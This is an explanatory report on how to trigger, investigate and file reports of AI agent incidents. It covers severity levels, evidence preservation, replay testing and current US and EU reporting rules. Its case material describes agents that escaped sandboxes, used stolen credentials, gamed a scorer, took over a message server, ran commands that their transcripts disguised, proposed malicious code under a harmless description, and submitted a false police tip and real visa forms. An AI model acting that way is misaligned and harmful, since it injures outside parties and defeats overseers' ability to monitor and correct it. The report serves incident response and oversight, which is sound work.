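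Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar case at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes him as saying that serious failures and near misses "may not trigger existing reporting requirements" but can still offer lessons. He proposed a small international pilot that would begin with a common set of incident categories.

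Banking and aviation rules already cover near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites the Basel II banking rules, which treat data on near misses as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules, which require no-blame investigations of near misses. AI rules rarely cover them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes explicit coverage of near misses in its criteria for scoring reporting arrangements, but many countries have no reporting duty that could be extended to near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, has 105 records on serious incident reporting. It found no provision in 78 of them, and the other 27 include provisions that only recommend reporting.

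One compromise, described by Bloomberg Government, would require reports of high-consequence events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and chemical or nuclear threats, but make reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall in the voluntary group. Arnold and Llerena say that under voluntary reporting, candid companies will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offsetting this with liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. It also recommends extending the EU's existing reporting duty to all types of incidents.

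Mandatory near-miss reporting also relies on judgement about what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable risk". Engineers could disagree about whether a blocked network request is a near miss or just a barrier working as intended. A rule can avoid this disagreement by requiring operators to count every blocked attempt but write an individual report only when something gets through.

### Actions that an attacker steered

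Besides planted instructions, the US definition of a control incident excludes the actions of a backdoored model, one that somebody has secretly altered to misbehave on a signal. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate parts of its updated guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Under the October practices, operators should still meet their existing cybersecurity reporting duties, so they may have to report an event even if an attacker was involved.

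But operators often don't know at first whether there was an attacker. A BleepingComputer article, summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, argues that the exclusion is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unclear when the incident happens, whereas the investigator does have an account, its permissions and a record of actions. BeyondTrust, which sponsored the article, sells products for managing accounts and permissions and so has a commercial interest in that emphasis, but the criticism is right. Ruling out planted instructions means reading everything the agent read, and proving that a model has a backdoor could take months.

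Excluding attacks helps a government measure how often agents depart from their tasks unprompted, but it is a bad way to decide whether to send a first notice. An operator could report the event with the cause marked "unknown" and classify it once the investigators have finished.

### How the threshold changes the number of reports

A broad reporting trigger could produce more reports than anyone can read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, relaying Axios, says the two companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took actions that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that confusing reporting with information sharing and incident response can lead to mechanisms "too broad to be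 actionable". If a small agency received 30,000 forms, it could easily overlook a report of the next Hugging Face incident.

The number of reports depends heavily on which events people count. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs and found six (about 0.004%) in which an agent got into an outside organisation's systems. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), a rate nearly 2,000 times as high.

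Neither figure is a base rate for AI agents. AISI's set-up was deliberately permissive, and one model took nearly all the actions. Eurasia Review warns against reading AISI's figure as a failure rate for commercial products. AISI counted actions against real people and organisations even when they failed, while Anthropic counted only cases where an agent gained access. By Anthropic's threshold, AISI's total would probably have been much smaller, perhaps zero.

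Anthropic's rate has its own weaknesses. The agents could reach outsiders only where someone had left a sandbox open, so the rate partly measures how often people made that mistake. The search also missed the January incident. Dividing the four incidents by the roughly 481 million transcripts in the later scan gives a rate of fewer than one per 100 million. That rate is lower because the later scan included many more transcripts, not because the agents had become safer.

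Even the six runs can be counted differently. Lebanon24 reports six incidents, while The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reports three cases. Both describe the same events, but the counts differ because four of the six runs attacked one company. Similarly, AISI's test could produce nineteen reports (one per action), ten (one per affected run) or one (for the whole test). A single report that gives the number of actions would be the most useful, because it would show readers that the actions had a common cause.

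Blocked attempts would add far more reports. Free Press Journal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of adversarial test runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts. An agency has no use for a narrative of each one, but it could learn a lot from the total, especially if the rate doubled with the next model. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could aggregate. This answers most of the objection about volume, provided that companies still report serious events individually.

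OpenAI has adopted broad criteria for its own disclosures. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework it published in September covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. An incident can qualify at any stage from development to deployment, even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern. OpenAI released only six cases with the framework, so broad criteria need not lead to many public reports. However, OpenAI decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many other events met its criteria.

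### A trigger built on observable facts

The person on call should be able to decide whether to report by looking at records, without a theory of what the agent wanted. Four facts would be enough for this. An event would be reportable if any one of them were true:

- The agent reached a system, network or account that its written task did not include.
- The agent sent, changed, published or took something on an outside party's systems without permission from both the operator and that party.
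- The agent obtained or used a credential that nobody had issued to it for the task.
- The agent changed, disabled or deleted logs, monitors or permissions.

None of these criteria requires a finding about deception, cause or catastrophic risk, and an action steered by an attacker would qualify like any other. If the activity came from an environment where agents were running, the operator would attribute it to an agent until the evidence suggested otherwise.

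The trigger depends on a written task. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices already ask operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action. An operator that has not done so should treat a disputed action as out of scope. Otherwise, operators could avoid reporting by writing vague instructions. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive with risk assessments. If a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

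This trigger would still miss some worrying behaviour. In one of OpenAI's six cases, a model suggested ways to fabricate data that it had not found, or to conceal its errors, but it crossed no boundary and affected no outside party. Lawmakers who want such cases reported could keep deception as an extra ground for reporting, as Arnold and Llerena would.

A severity scale would then determine how much attention each event gets:

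| Level | Observable facts | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent tried to cross a boundary, and the operator's own barrier held | Add to a periodic count |
| 1 | The agent crossed a boundary, but the effects stayed inside the operator's systems or with a customer who can easily undo them | Short entry in a periodic summary |
| 2 | The agent sent, changed or published something on an outside party's systems, without gaining credentials, private data or control | Individual report, and notice to the affected party |
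| 3 | The agent gained credentials, private data or control of a system, or altered monitoring | Urgent first notice, before the cause is known |
| 4 | Someone was injured, an essential service stopped, or the operator cannot stop the agent | Emergency notice |

The operator would use the highest level that any known fact supports and raise it if new facts support a higher one. Runs with the same cause would go into one report that gives the number of runs. Uncertainty about the cause would not lower the level, but the report should state it separately. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* describes a similar approach in earlier research on incident databases, which marked each causal claim to show how well established it was.

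On this scale, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's malicious package are level 3 because the agents obtained or used outsiders' credentials. The wiki posts and the AISI code proposal are level 2. The egg purchase would be level 1 if the customer could cancel the order.

OpenAI's package server is a harder case. When responders found on 5 July that somebody had gained administrator rights over it, they knew of no affected party and might reasonably have wondered whether an agent was responsible. The EU definition would not have applied without harm, and the state definition would have required proof of deception and of increased catastrophic risk. The US definition would have applied only if the responders could link the takeover to an agent and had no sign of an attacker. Under the observable-facts trigger, the takeover of a server that agents were using would have been enough for level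 3. An urgent notice would have been due three days before the agents escaped. The notice might not have changed OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, but it would have given people outside the on-call team a chance to object.

The false police tip is also borderline, but it is reportable because nobody had given the agent permission to contact the police, and no police force invites invented evidence. An operator could argue that the agent crossed no boundary, since Anthropic's instructions did not explicitly rule out submitting forms and the website invited the public to send tips. The event is level 2 rather than a blocked attempt at level 0, because the spam filter that caught the tip belonged to the website and none of Anthropic's own barriers had stopped the submission. The police should receive a notice even though no investigator saw the tip.

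## Preserving evidence, reconstructing events and writing the report

Once an event meets the trigger, the operator has to stop the agent, but a hasty stop can destroy evidence. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the package server that its agents had taken over. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this erased every message the agents had left on the server. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later investigated the attack on Hugging Face and saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

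### Stopping the run

The operator should cut off what the agent can reach first and deal with the machine afterwards:

1. Note which credentials the agent holds, then disable them and close its outside connections.
2. Pause the harness, so that it carries out no more tool calls.
3. Suspend the machine and copy its memory and disk before anyone shuts it down or resets it.
4. Turn off automatic deletion for every log that covers the run.
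5. Pause other agents with the same model, task or set-up until someone has checked them.

If the agent is doing serious damage and the first two steps don't stop it, the operator should switch everything off and accept the loss of evidence.

Credentials come first because an agent can act through many services at once. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop such an agent. In an abstract for the workshop (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment has to be based on what the agent is allowed to do, not on which part of the network it is in.

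The US practices of October 2026 recommend shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. This is sensible because a monitor that an agent has disabled looks the same to operators as one that has crashed.

The practices also recommend single-use machines where possible. These make escapes less damaging, but operators usually delete them automatically when a run ends, along with any data nobody has copied. Operators therefore need a rule that any alert suspends deletion.

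Good records also let an operator suspend fewer systems during an incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

### What to keep

| Evidence | What it can settle | How operators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, with the time of every tool call | What the agent read, tried and did | The harness saves only the final answer, or only start and end times |
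| Refused and failed tool calls | Which other routes the agent tried, and which barriers held | The harness records only successful calls |
| Network and host logs | Which outside systems the agent reached | The logs expire, or the agent could edit them |
| Credentials used: issuer, permissions, holder | Whether the agent exceeded its permissions | Staff delete a key before noting what it allowed |
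| Model version and settings; for an unreleased model, the weights and intermediate versions | Which model acted, and whether it runs anywhere else | The developer updates or deletes the model |
| Image of the environment, including harness code and network settings | Whether the agent escaped or the sandbox was open | Automatic clean-up |
| Written task, instructions and permissions | Whether the action was out of scope | Somebody corrects the shared document afterwards |
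| Alerts, and who saw them and what they decided | When the operator could have known | Chat messages expire |

National Law Review's summary of the US practices includes most of these items. The agencies want operators to preserve weights, environments and rejected tool calls as far as the investigation needs them, and to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. The summary does not list the written task or the handling of alerts, but an operator should keep records of both.

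The person who copies a file should record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Copies should be stored where neither the agents nor the team under investigation has write access. Each time the evidence changes hands, someone should note who received it and when. Investigators call this record the chain of custody, and NIST's *Incident Response* page lists official guides to it.

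Ordinary forensic practice does not cover everything in the table. NIST's report on its May workshop, Internal Report 8621, identifies the gaps. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry" (records of the agent's reasoning and execution), common formats for documenting incidents, and better ways to trace work that passes between agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its log-management guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. Operators cannot wait for an update, because any evidence a harness doesn't record will be missing from the next investigation.

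### Building the timeline

An investigator should build the timeline from logs that the agent could not alter, then add the agent's own record. In the version of the krone test where the contractor blocked every route and the agent escaped, the cloud host's traffic records show a connection to the rate company at 02:13, and the rate company's log shows the changed rate at 02:14. The investigator opens the trajectory only after placing these events on the timeline, to see what the agent had read and tried by 02:13.

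Each entry should state its source and whether the agent could have written to that source. Clocks also need checking because, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, agents may run in parallel on many machines whose clocks disagree. A two-minute error could place the changed rate before the connection that caused it.

The agent's own account belongs in a separate column. It can help an investigator decide where to look, so TechRadar's contributor goes slightly too far in advising companies to treat it as a claim and not as evidence. But the account can mislead even when everything in it is true. The krone agent finished by correctly reporting that the invoice totals were right, but they were right because it had changed the exchange rate.

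The investigator then looks for sibling agents, meaning other runs that could have done the same thing. The obvious candidates share a model or a task with the original run. Runs that share a server, an account or a credential with it are easier to miss because their tasks may be different.

### Testing causes by replay

An operator can replay the agent's recorded commands in a rebuilt sandbox that has the new barrier. Because the commands are fixed, this is a good test of whether the barrier would have stopped that particular escape.

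Running the model again to learn why it acted gives much weaker evidence. A model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference at turn 3 can lead to different actions by turn 40. Web pages and outside services may also have changed. Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the exact model version and settings such as the random seed (the number that starts the random choices). Reusing these reduces the variation but may not remove it. Lambros goes further, saying that forensics "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". In practice, the operator has to save the model, settings, tools and environment before it knows it will need them.

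A few replays without an escape prove very little. If an agent escapes in 1.5% of runs, the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in adversarial tests, there is about a 22% chance (0.985^100) that 100 replays will show no escape. After 100 replays without an escape, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%.

Comparisons are more informative. The contractor could start 200 replays from the turn before the krone escape, in a closed copy of the environment with an imitation rate server, adding the missing krone rate to the saved file in half of them. If the agent escaped in 30 of the 100 unchanged replays and in 2 of the 100 with the rate added, the missing rate was probably one of the causes. Anthropic's experiments with the edited record of the PyPI incident worked similarly.

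Ezell and colleagues supply a useful list of causes to test. It covers system factors, such as training or harness code; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, which are observable failures in how an agent notices, interprets, decides or acts. In the krone case, the missing rate is a contextual factor, and treating "the totals match" as the whole goal would be an error of understanding. The contractor can fix the saved file but needs the developer to change the model.

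People should verify the key facts against the original records before anyone relies on the findings. The US practices also call for a cross-check by models from a different family than the model under investigation. A related model may share the investigated model's blind spots or accept its excuses.

### Restarting

Under the US practices, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the weights, harness and tools, and patch or report every weakness the agent exploited. They should also test the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms before any agent runs again. Senior leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and somebody records the decision.

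OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why the tests matter. The company had dealt with the weakness behind the takeover, but the new server still did not isolate users from one another, and within a day agents were leaving messages on it again. On 26 June, an agent had found an earlier message board on the old server. Replaying that transcript against the new server might have exposed the remaining problem.

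Incidents during training need extra care because the model may learn from whatever happens next. The practices recommend recovery that neither reinforces the unwanted behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model's reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating, so such penalties can make later investigations harder.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

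The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public example of most of these steps, including some that went badly. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

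The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could question staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that was most involved, which preserved the evidence but prevented the investigators from running replays with it.

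At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had touched the main message board, and found 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300. With the larger set, the investigators learned on the third visit that a recurring word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the work.

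The investigators also had the message board as a second record to compare with the transcripts. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that each came from. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, and a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. This check takes little work, and other investigators could use it wherever agents leave traces in a shared system.

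The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' task was to exploit a specified weakness in software, but the test's developers estimate that this was impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out early on how to produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The reasoning text was therefore wrong about how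 answers were checked, but it was the best evidence of why the agents behaved as they did.

The transcripts were also open to tampering. Some agents developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Their automated search had missed at least one agent that they knew had used this method.

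Other problems came from how OpenAI had kept the records:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them and check the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Resets of the agents' environments had wiped small parts of many transcripts.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the servers behind it, so they could have edited the messages. The investigators think this unlikely.

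The volume of material caused the most serious weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI first had to turn off filters that interfered with analysing material about cyberattacks. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent flagged the summary as possibly too harsh because other agents on the board had approved the plan.

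GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so this was the arrangement that the US practices advised against two months later. Wijk and colleagues admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Their counts and sequence of events deserve more trust than their account of motives, because they could compare the counts with two separate records. Their account of motives depended heavily on what one model selected to show them about related models.

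OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions unless the text says so. The investigators say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

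A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and said OpenAI should not take full credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, particularly because the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes was out of scope. But the commenter overlooks how much access improved after the investigators complained about gaps in the data.

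The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want a full inquiry to trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible, and to test whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

### Three proposals for what a report should contain

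Ezell and colleagues worked from theory, adapting methods for investigating human error in aviation and other industries. They linked each possible cause to the information needed to test it, then tried their approach on public information about EchoLeak. In the work by Pustozerova and colleagues, two editorial authors compared agents with other AI systems and combined the views of 23 experts, who did not necessarily endorse every part. Pustozerova and colleagues deal mainly with attacks on agents, but say that their description of the agent could also be used for incidents that an agent caused.

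*The Agent Incident Registry* searched 17 kinds of source for published cases, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to reach 487 records. Every record needs a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels and another checked them all, but the checker could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people would independently choose the same ones.

| | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | *The Agent Incident Registry* |
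|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Finding causes | Describing attacks on agents | Comparing public cases with security tests |
| The agent | Exact model and system version, settings | Permissions, memory, actual and potential autonomy | Capabilities, autonomy, vendor |
| The event | Redacted logs of inputs, reasoning and actions | Full path, including what the agent read from and wrote to memory | How it began, who or what acted, consequences |
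| Tools | Version, possible actions, access requirements | Tools available and tools used | Capabilities; too little public information on privileges to analyse |
| Several agents | Inputs and outputs of every model | Delegation, trust boundaries, messages between agents | One record for a whole campaign |

The list by Ezell and colleagues is the best basis for a general form because it separates what goes into the report from what the operator keeps for investigators. For example, a first notice needs the model version but not the training history. The list also needs the items on memory and delegation from Pustozerova and colleagues. Without them, a form would miss most of what the Hugging Face agents did together.

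*The Agent Incident Registry* separates harm that happened from harm that was only shown to be possible, and it marks facts as unknown where the source doesn't establish them. Both are good practices. Public accounts are weakest on tool privileges, financial losses and the performance of safeguards, which the registry left out of its main analysis because too few sources covered them. A report form should include specific questions about all three.

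Expert opinion and published cases cannot show whether an engineer could complete such a form on the night of an incident, which is a reason to keep the first stage very short.

### First notice, interim report and final report

The first notice should give the recipient enough information to act. It should contain the time, the affected system, what the agent did there, what the recipient should do, and how to reach someone who knows more.

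The **interim report** establishes the extent of the event. It adds the timeline, the number of sibling agents, other affected parties, and the tools and permissions involved, and lists the evidence the operator has, has requested or has lost. If the first notice contained an error, the operator corrects it openly in the interim report and keeps the old version, because somebody may already have acted on it. The operator should send the interim report when the search for siblings is finished or by the date promised in the first notice, whichever comes first.

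The **final report** explains what caused the event and what has changed. It gives the evidence for each cause, including the number of replays and their results. It also covers who checked the findings, which questions remain open, and the decision to restart. Under the US practices, voluntary reports should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and their explanation, not only on which systems the agent compromised. An operator that never finds the cause should still send a final report. Even a finding such as "We could not determine why, because the logs for 2 November no longer exist" is useful to other operators who can still change how long they keep their own logs.

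All three stages should use the same incident number and field names so that a reader can see which entries marked "unknown" have since been answered.

This is a first notice for the krone escape, with invented names and details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | First notice, version 1. Incident EE-0417. Cause unknown. |
| Sent | 3 November 2026, 09:20 UTC |
| From | Example Evaluations, which ran the test. Duty engineer available day and night through our main switchboard. |
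| To | Example Rates, security contact. Copies to the model developer, the cloud host and the receiving body. |
| What happened | At 02:14 UTC today, an AI agent in our test changed your published euro rate for the Norwegian krone from 11.74 to 11.47. |
| Boundary crossed | The agent's sandbox should have had no outside connection. The agent reached your live server. |
| What to do now | Restore the rate. Disable the key ending in 7Q4. Check for other activity from address 203.0.113.25 between 01:50 and 02:31 UTC. |
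| Still going on? | This run ended at 02:31 UTC. We have paused 14 similar runs and are checking them. |
| Known effects | One changed rate. We do not know whether the agent read or changed anything else, or whether your customers used the false rate. |
| Severity | Level 3: the agent used a live key that nobody had issued to it for the task. |
| Agent | Developer's test build 4.2, harness version 1.9 |
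| Evidence we hold | Trajectory with refused tool calls, network logs, copy of the machine |
| Please keep | Your access logs and rate history for 2 to 4 November |
| Not yet known | How the agent passed the barrier; whether text it had read steered it; whether other runs reached you |
| Next update | 4 November, 09:00 UTC, or sooner if we find further effects |

The notice includes no motive or technical account of the escape because Example Rates needs neither to restore the rate. The time and network address let the company check the notice against its own log. This matters because an unexpected email asking someone to disable a key looks a lot like fraud, and a careful recipient will look up the switchboard number independently before acting.

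### When evidence is missing or unsafe to share

Logs often expire before anyone knows they matter. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic evidently keeps its own test records longer. Under a 30-day limit, the record of the false police tip would have disappeared six weeks before Anthropic found it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months. Even six months would have been too short for the first visa forms, which Anthropic found after 13 months.

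Two years would be a sensible minimum for keeping logs of any test run that could have reached an outside system. If full transcripts take up too much space, the operator could keep tool calls and network logs for longer than the rest. Affected parties also need to keep their logs for a long time. The TechRadar piece points out that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and by then a company that kept logs for 90 days would have had none left to compare with Google's account. If a log has expired, the report should give the expiry date and the retention rule. A replay or the agent's own summary cannot replace the missing log.

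The vendor of a hosted agent may hold the evidence, so a company that uses one should ask the vendor on the first day to preserve the trajectory, giving the account, the time window and any run number. The company also needs a contract that obliges the vendor to respond. Participants at NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, and the lawyers in National Law Review advise companies to review their terms on cooperation and confidentiality. If the vendor refuses, the report can list the item as "held by vendor, requested 3 November, not received". This is more honest than leaving the field blank, and it lets the receiving body know whom to ask.

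Trajectories can contain names, emails, customer records and working passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping complete ones for investigators. Using a consistent code for each name, such as "Customer A", protects the person and still lets a reader follow what happened. The National Law Review lawyers recommend settling conflicts between evidence preservation and privacy duties before an incident. An engineer who first discovers such a conflict during an incident may well delete the wrong data.

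A detailed account of an escape can also help someone repeat it. The main report should describe the boundary the agent crossed and the effects, while a restricted annex gives the maker of the faulty software the details needed to fix it. Operators can use redaction to hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones, so each removal should carry a reason such as "personal data" or "unrepaired weakness". Someone outside the operator should confirm that nothing important was removed without a stated reason, as the METR and Redwood investigators did.

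The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues also worried about attacks on the reporting system. A trajectory from an agent that followed planted instructions will contain those instructions, which could then reach an AI model that the receiving body uses to sort reports. The US practices tell operators to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the model that monitors it. A receiving body should treat every transcript it accepts the same way, and should not let the model that reads them send, delete or approve anything.

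## Who must be told under current rules, and how fast

The AI laws of California and the European Union require model developers to report incidents to governments. Neither requires an operator to warn the outside organisation whose systems its agent entered. Because the reporting duty falls on developers, an evaluation contractor that causes an incident usually does not have to file a report. US federal officials ask for more, but their guidance is voluntary, and a statement by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, named no penalty.

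The table lists the main AI-specific reporting routes as of early December 2026. New York rewrote its Act after passing it, and Congress could still change the bill in the last row, so developers should check both texts before relying on these entries.

| Rule | Who reports | Receiving body | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practices of October 2026 | Operators | Affected parties, then NIST and the NSA, then the public | No number of days | No promise of legal privilege | None | Voluntary |
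| Super Intelligence Force statement | AI companies | The Force | Immediately | Not stated | None stated | Announced 9 October; reporting process pending |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if lives are at risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from public records requests; the state may pass reports to other public bodies | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force |
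| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Check final text | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
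| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Companies that sign it | Same as the Act | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as the Act | None of its own | Voluntary to sign |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | None; sharing is continuous | Forum's own channels | No legal penalty | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies with very costly, high-revenue systems | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Check bill text | Up to $2 million a day | Pending |

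### The October practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ends with three reporting practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. According to National Law Review, operators should follow these throughout an incident, not only after it ends.

The first practice covers every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if that party was not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include the sandbox host's customer and the person whose account the agents used to store files. Neither was the final target, and they would have had little reason to suspect that an AI company's test was involved.

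Operators should first make any reports to government that the law already requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and reports to law enforcement. The main federal cyber reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so reporting to CISA is mostly voluntary too. Operators should then send information about control incidents and near misses to two specialist centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

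Public sharing comes last. The Vanguard USA quotes the agencies as wanting it "as early as feasible" where appropriate, which leaves the operator to choose the date. Operators also have to judge which events are serious enough to report, because the agencies say some practices may apply only above a certain severity but list severity scores as future work.

The security executive writing in TechRadar complains that the practices are meant for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the affected parties he lists was doing either when an agent reached it. He is right that the practices give little help to a company that finds an agent in its logs. But the agencies also ask operators to set up channels for affected parties to report incidents. Such a channel would have helped the wiki's moderator if he had known whose agents were posting.

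The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. They sell legal advice and may benefit from this prediction, but it is plausible. A contractor that ignored the practices and then damaged somebody's systems would have to justify rejecting the judgment of three federal agencies.

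### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Force on 4 October. Four days later, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead.

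The Force responded on 9 October with a statement that it gave first to Axios. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), published there, described the statement as a mandate. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force called notification and remedy a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement gave no means of enforcement or penalty.

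The statement probably did not create a legal duty. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, cited the visa case as one reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). If the Force was still considering a mandate then, it had probably not imposed one eight days earlier. US officials also generally need a statute or a properly made regulation to fine a private company for failing to report.

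A developer would still be unwise to ignore the Force. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", and the federal government is or could become a customer of most large AI companies. Clayton also says that the Force told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. No state or EU AI law in the table requires as much help for affected parties, although the Force gave this instruction to one company, after the incident.

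The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, will build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Hoefer points out that this scope is broader than that of the October practices, which concentrate on agents that cross a boundary without instruction. A company could therefore have to tell the Force about a user who tricked its chatbot, although CAISSI would not count that as a control incident.

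At its meeting, the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. The report will cover "model control and accountability", cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

The Force's 120-day deadline falls on 1 February 2027 if counted from the Force's creation, as MeriTalk does, or on 12 February if counted from the adoption of its charter, as Stan and Gold do. The deadline is for recommendations to the president, so a binding reporting rule is unlikely to start on either date.

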